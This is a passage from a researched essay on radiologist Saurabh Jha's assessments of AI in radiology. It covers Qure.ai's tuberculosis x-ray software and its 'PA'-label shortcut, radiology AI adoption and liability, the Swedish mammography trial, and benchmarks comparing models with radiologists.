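Tuberculosis affects about 10 million people a year and kills 1.6 million, by Jha's figures. Another reason it suited the software is that a normal chest x-ray practically rules out active disease in the lungs, though an abnormal one could mean many things. A genetic test called Xpert is much more specific and takes two hours, but at $10 to $20 it is too expensive to use on everyone. Madhu Pai, an epidemiologist at McGill University, therefore recommended using x-rays to decide who gets the Xpert test.

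Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis, and x-rays flag 100 people, including all 10. Xpert, with the 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity that Jha gives, would then find 9 cases and raise about 2 false alarms. Testing all 1,000 people with Xpert would still find 9 cases but raise about 20 false alarms, at ten times the cost. A false alarm from the x-ray software leads to a two-hour test. The kidney predictor had no such follow-up test, which is a good reason for Jha to judge the two so differently. But this benefit depends on the people flagged by x-ray then taking the Xpert test. Pai said that the World Health Organization feared overtreatment if doctors relied on x-rays alone, as many private doctors in India already did.

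The company collected 2.5 million chest x-rays after Warier spent two years travelling to ask hospitals for them. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.84, but it scored a perfect 1 on x-rays from a new hospital. Preetham Sreenivas, who led the project, refused to celebrate. Algorithms usually do worse in a new hospital because they have adapted to the machines and patients of the old ones, and not even a radiologist gets every chest x-ray right.

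In the second part of *Artificial Intelligence vs. Tuberculosis*, Jha describes being in the room as Sreenivas and three colleagues stayed up late going through the x-rays. Jha guessed that this hospital's radiologists were unusually consistent about the corner where the lung meets the diaphragm. Around the fiftieth x-ray, Tarun Raj noticed that every abnormal x-ray had the letters "PA" on it and none of the normal ones did. The hospital used the letters to keep track of its abnormal x-rays, and the software had only detected the letters. Raj compared it to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his owner's face.

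Jha doesn't explain how software trained elsewhere had learned what this hospital's mark meant, but presumably the team had already trained it on some of the hospital's x-rays. The perfect score was worthless either way, because the software could not have relied on the letters anywhere else.

Establishing the ground truth was harder than dealing with the letters. Lungs aren't removed to check a radiologist's reading, so the team relied on radiologists' reports. They wrote a program with nearly 2,500 rules to extract the findings, partly because radiologists use different words, such as "opacity" and "consolidation", for the same thing. In a check of 1,930 reports, the program labeled no abnormal reports as normal, but it labeled 6% of the normal ones as abnormal. Jha attributes these errors to the vague words radiologists use when they think nothing is wrong. Radiologists also disagree about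 what counts as abnormal. When the corner of the lung looks blunt, some report fluid, some only describe the appearance and some ignore it, and Jha says he does all three on different days.

The company's final test used about 2,000 x-rays from hospitals in Calcutta, Pune and Mysore. Three radiologists read each one independently, and the majority decided the ground truth. The software's AUC for telling abnormal x-rays from normal ones was 0.92, about the same as the kidney predictor's. Its highest AUC was 0.96, for enlarged hearts. The radiologists had a numerical rule for that finding (the heart is more than half the width of the chest) and agreed on it 92% of the time, compared with only 85% for normal x-rays.

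The 0.92 is hard to interpret. The same software had scored 0.86 on x-rays from its original sources, so it had again scored higher in new hospitals. Jha attributes this to the test containing fewer borderline findings, which would make it easier than daily practice. Individual radiologists beat the software, but they had an advantage because each cast one of the three votes that decided the right answer. In one case, the software flagged a shadow in the lower left lung, and one radiologist agreed but two did not. It counted as a false alarm, although Jha thought the shadow was real. Even if software read x-rays better than radiologists, a test like this couldn't show it.

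The second part ends as the health authority in Baran, a district of Rajasthan, takes an interest in the software. Ammar Jagirdar, the product manager, reckoned that building a product was 20% of the work and getting people to use it was the other 80%. Jha hints that the trouble in Rajasthan was a culture that "couldn't be bothered changing", and promises a third part, which doesn't seem to have appeared. He had originally announced a series of two, then extended it to three in the second part. The next post on the blog's list of his work is his essay on coronavirus testing. The list isn't conclusive, since it also omits the first part, but the pandemic would explain a delay.

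## AI in Nepal and in American hospitals, 2020 to 2026

Qure.ai made its software for places that had no radiologists, but American companies had to sell theirs to radiologists, and by 2020 few of them were buying. Isidro and Jha (2020) tried to explain why in an opinion piece for Wharton, Penn's business school, where Ulysses Isidro was a student. They begin with the radiology society's 2019 meeting in Chicago, where the AI companies had their stands in the basement.

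Startups had raised more than $500 million in the previous few years. Some products looked for a single urgent problem, such as bleeding in the brain, while others moved urgent scans up the queue or measured lung nodules. Isidro and Jha thought radiologists worried less about losing their jobs to this software than about it slowing them down. Radiologists were already reading scans about as fast as they could, and they did not want a product separate from the program they used to view them. Medicare and private insurers did not pay for AI, and nobody knew whether a radiologist would be liable for something the software missed. Isidro and Jha warned that the market was "at risk of extinction or irrelevance" and suggested selling to emergency doctors and neurologists in the meantime.

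The market survived. Perrone (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Some of the AI techniques are so good*, that by 2024 the FDA had cleared more than 700 medical AI programs, over three-quarters of them for radiology. Estimates of how widely radiologists use them are hard to reconcile. Perrone cites an estimate that 2% of radiology practices do. In Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists do.

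Isidro and Jha's point about payment has good historical support, because radiologists have widely used a poor product when they were paid to. Mousa describes older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Medicare began paying for it in 2001, and radiologists earned $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of community clinics, those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

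### "Algorithms at the Gate"

In *Algorithms at the Gate*, an essay published in *JAMA* in October 2023, Jha argued that radiologists had little reason to want faster software either, and called their situation a "productivity quagmire". Employers judge and reward radiologists by the number of scans they read. Payment per scan has fallen while the number of images in each scan has grown, so radiologists have kept up by reading faster. If software saved them an hour, Jha expected that a smaller group of radiologists would work just as hard and read more scans, rather than go home early.

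Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27% for plain x-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the change. Doctors ordered more scans, and hospitals did not lay off radiologists. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Companies also sell AI as a second check on radiologists' readings. Jha was wary of this because greater sensitivity often means lower specificity. "There is no free ROC lunch," he wrote, referring to the curve that plots this trade-off. Strictly, the rule applies to one program at different settings, and a better program can improve both. Jha also worried that inexperienced radiologists might be unable to ignore false alarms, and that radiologists in general, who he thought already hedged too much, would hedge more in case the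 software saw something they hadn't.

A third use is to let software clear the normal scans and leave the rest to radiologists. Jha thought this sounded better than it was, since "normal" is arguably the hardest diagnosis. A normal scan doesn't mean the patient is well, and healthy bodies vary widely. The heaviest radiology book he owns, which he still hasn't finished, is an atlas of normal variants that look like disease.

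He was more hopeful about AI for tasks beyond the radiology report. Software already alerts neurologists to strokes they may be able to treat, sometimes before a radiologist has seen the scan. He suggested that it could also check whether a patient with diseased heart arteries was taking enough of a statin. This suggestion is surprising, given what he wrote about Mrs. Patel and her calcium scan, because it would automate the step from an abnormal scan to years of medication.

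The essay opens with a joke about prophecies of "AI-mediated extinction", meaning the extinction of radiologists rather than humanity. Jha's known skepticism about AI concerns medicine and jobs.

### Everest Base Camp

Near the end of the essay, Jha turned briefly to AI in poorer countries. A year earlier he had helped carry a battery-powered x-ray machine to Everest Base Camp, 5,364 meters above sea level. The machine came from MinXray, an American company. Qure.ai supplied software that could detect 30 kinds of abnormality on a chest x-ray and write a report.

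Accounts differ on who led the trip. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *World record achieved in Nepal for x-ray at highest altitude*, Jha and Mike Cairnie, a sales director at MinXray, led it with several colleagues and called it Project Khumbu. Imaging Technology News' *Portable digital radiography brought to remote locations in Nepal* (2022) names only Cairnie, who traveled with "three medical professionals from Qure.ai". If Jha was one of the three, the magazine misstated his employer.

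The team took several sets of test images. On April 21, 2022, Cairnie x-rayed the chest of Ang Kaji, the expedition's head sherpa, and Guinness recognized this as the highest-altitude use of an x-ray machine. The trip showed that people can carry the equipment in a backpack and that it works at that altitude. Neither article reports any patient results or the software's accuracy there. Jha told AuntMinnieEurope that the x-ray was "metaphorical for the possibilities" of AI in remote areas.

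Neither article reports who paid for the expedition. In a disclosure dated September 12, 2024, for a medical education course, Jha told UT Southwestern that he had no financial relationships to declare. American rules for such courses require disclosure of relationships from the previous two years, so his answer need not cover the trip. Whether or not money was involved, he has been close to Qure.ai. He sat up late with its engineers in Mumbai and traveled to Everest with its software. That closeness is a reason for caution about his praise of tuberculosis software. It is less of a reason to discount his doubts about AI in American hospitals, since a friend of AI companies would be more likely to err towards enthusiasm.

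Jha has discussed the two subjects separately. In a 2024 interview with the editor in chief of *JAMA*, he discussed how AI could bring imaging to remote, high-altitude and low-income areas. In a 2025 podcast for the Radiological Society of North America, he talked about which radiology products were delivering value and which were hype.

### The backseat driver and the five missed x-rays

Perrone quoted Jha's backseat-driver comparison in May 2024, and Wachter's 2026 book made it better known. Jha told Perrone that only an extremely accurate and reliable algorithm would let radiologists step away. Perrone adds that radiologists will probably keep checking everything the software does because they may be held legally responsible for an error.

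Suppose software sorts 10,000 chest x-rays, of which 500 are abnormal, with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 495 of the abnormal x-rays and 950 of the normal ones. It clears the other 8,555, including five that are abnormal. A radiologist who is liable for those five but doesn't know which they are has to recheck all 8,555. The radiologist must also read the 1,445 flagged x-rays, so the software saves no reading.

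More accurate software doesn't reduce the number of x-rays a radiologist would have to recheck to find every abnormality it missed. At 99.9% sensitivity, it would miss one abnormal x-ray in every 20,000 it sorted, but finding that one would still mean rechecking all the x-rays it had marked normal. Near-perfect accuracy helps only because it makes it reasonable to skip that recheck.

But people miss things too. Perrone cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that routine mammograms miss about 20% of breast cancers. A radiologist working alone who found 90% of the 500 abnormal x-rays would miss 50, ten times as many as the software. Jha's standard makes sense for a radiologist who might be sued, but less sense for patients, who would be better off with the software than with that radiologist, and better still with both if a radiologist had the time.

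Pushkin's summary of its episode with Jha includes two of his arguments from 2023, that it is harder to diagnose a scan as normal than to diagnose disease and that AI benefits experts but is risky for novices. The second argument is plausible, but there is evidence that experience offers limited protection. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which 20 breast screening specialists read mammograms with computer prompts, and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists found barely half of the cancers, while the other group found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark, perhaps because the specialists took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

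The software in that experiment was primitive, but better tools may make doctors worse at working without them. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* mentions a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

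### Jobs, speed and the Swedish trial

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 open job postings for American radiologists in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. These figures count against Hinton's forecast, but they can't show whether AI saves time, because demand growing this fast could mask any time saved.

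The forecast may have added to the shortage. Wachter writes that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020 because students thought the career too risky. Training takes five or six years, so anyone put off in 2020 would otherwise be starting work about now. But the number of American students choosing the specialty had nearly doubled by 2024.

The evidence on speed is mixed, and much of it comes from people selling a product. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who cofounded Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company's software saves nearly an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of reports. Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that some new "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, reports that the radiologist Nina Kottler found robust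 efficiency gains with generative AI. Pari Pandharipande, the head of Jha's department, is more optimistic than he is, and discusses how AI is making radiologists more efficient in Knowledge at Wharton's *Where AI Meets Medicine*.

Jha and the optimists may both be right, because they are often talking about different software. Programs that draft reports save radiologists some typing, and they would have checked the wording anyway, while programs that mark shadows give them more to check. Langlotz's complaint about lost time concerned detection and triage tools. Some evidence also suggests that AI makes the job more tiring. Wachter cites a 2024 study of 6,726 radiologists in China, in which those who used AI had a burnout rate 20% higher than those who didn't. But radiologists who were already exhausted may have been more likely to turn to AI.

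The Swedish mammography trial is the best evidence against Jha's skepticism. According to Lund University, its software sorted mammograms for one or two readers and also marked suspicious spots, much like the backseat driver Jha described. The 44% cut in reading work comes from a 2023 interim report, which left open whether the reduced reading had caused cancers to be missed.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson answered this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial had now enrolled 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening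 noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, the kind of relative figure that Jha dislikes. It comes to about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the trial was designed to find out whether the AI group did worse, and it didn't. Radiologists did much less reading and did not miss more cancers.

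### Whether accuracy or the rules protect radiologists

Some hospital leaders think AI could already do much of radiologists' work and that only the law prevents it. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said at a forum in March 2026, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He wants software to read mammograms and x-rays first, with radiologists checking only the ones it marks as abnormal. In the example above, this would cut the number of x-rays the radiologist reads from 10,000 to 1,445, but the software would miss five abnormal ones.

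American rules do hinder autonomous AI. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Mousa explains that the FDA requires much more of autonomous AI than of assistive AI. For example, the makers of autonomous software must prove that it will reject a blurry image. Many malpractice insurers now exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Radiologists have also helped keep the rules strict. After the FDA held a workshop on autonomous software in 2020, radiologists wrote to say that approving it would be premature, Perrone reports. In 2022, European regulators approved a program from the company Oxipit that writes reports on healthy chest x-rays by itself.

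Jha could accept much of this, since he and Isidro had listed payment and liability among the obstacles in 2020. It is a bigger problem for people who cite the growing number of radiologists as proof that AI can't do their job, because if the law requires a radiologist, hospitals will hire radiologists whether or not the software can work without them.

The claims for replacement are also weaker than they sound. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, told the same forum that when his system's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That rate depends heavily on how many of the women have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 do, missing 3 means the software catches 94% of cancers, but if only 6 do, it misses half.

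Mousa writes that software's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points in a new hospital, and that 38% of the programs whose makers reported the number of test sites in 2024 had been tested at only one hospital. Rishi Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that without a radiologist, hospitals and software companies are left to argue over who is responsible for a mistake. Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals replaced them, but the problem he describes is real.

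General-purpose AI models are improving quickly and could eventually weaken the objection that each radiology program looks for only one thing. CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on difficult cases in a benchmark named Radiology's Last Exam. In September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, and the best model about 30%. Two months later, a new Google model reached 51%, ahead of the 45% that trainee radiologists had scored, according to the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

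The second version of the test, in 2026, has 200 cases and takes account of confidence. A confident right answer earns full marks, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758, The Decoder reports, although the best model nearly matched the radiologists in plain accuracy. Two readers with the same accuracy can get very different scores. If both get 120 cases right with full confidence, one who answers "I don't know" to the other 80 scores 1,200, while one who guesses them all wrong with full confidence scores 400. A hospital could let the first reader work alone on the cases it was sure about, but would need someone to check all of the second reader's work.

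The benchmark consists of hard cases, so it can't show how well these models clear ordinary normal scans. The laboratory plans to add newer models as they appear. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a separate study of more routine images, found that three radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of chest x-ray questions, and that some of the systems answered without using the x-ray.

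Topol, Jha's 2016 co-author, has come to hold a view close to the backseat-driver complaint. In a 2025 editorial, he and Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard argued that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same work side by side, because radiologists don't know when to trust the software. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways of dividing the work. The AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, the radiologist could read first and leave the report to the AI, or the two could split the cases, with AI clearing some normal scans alone.

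The last arrangement is close to what Katz wants, although Topol and Rajpurkar would start with pilot programs and publish the results. It would also let software take over some of the work, as Jha asked, but on the normal scans that he considers hardest. The rules may well be what is holding software back now on screening mammograms, but accuracy still looks like the bigger obstacle for a CT that could show any of hundreds of diseases. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test software working alone. Its lead researcher, Kristina Lång, told Perrone that a radiologist should make the final diagnosis in every case.
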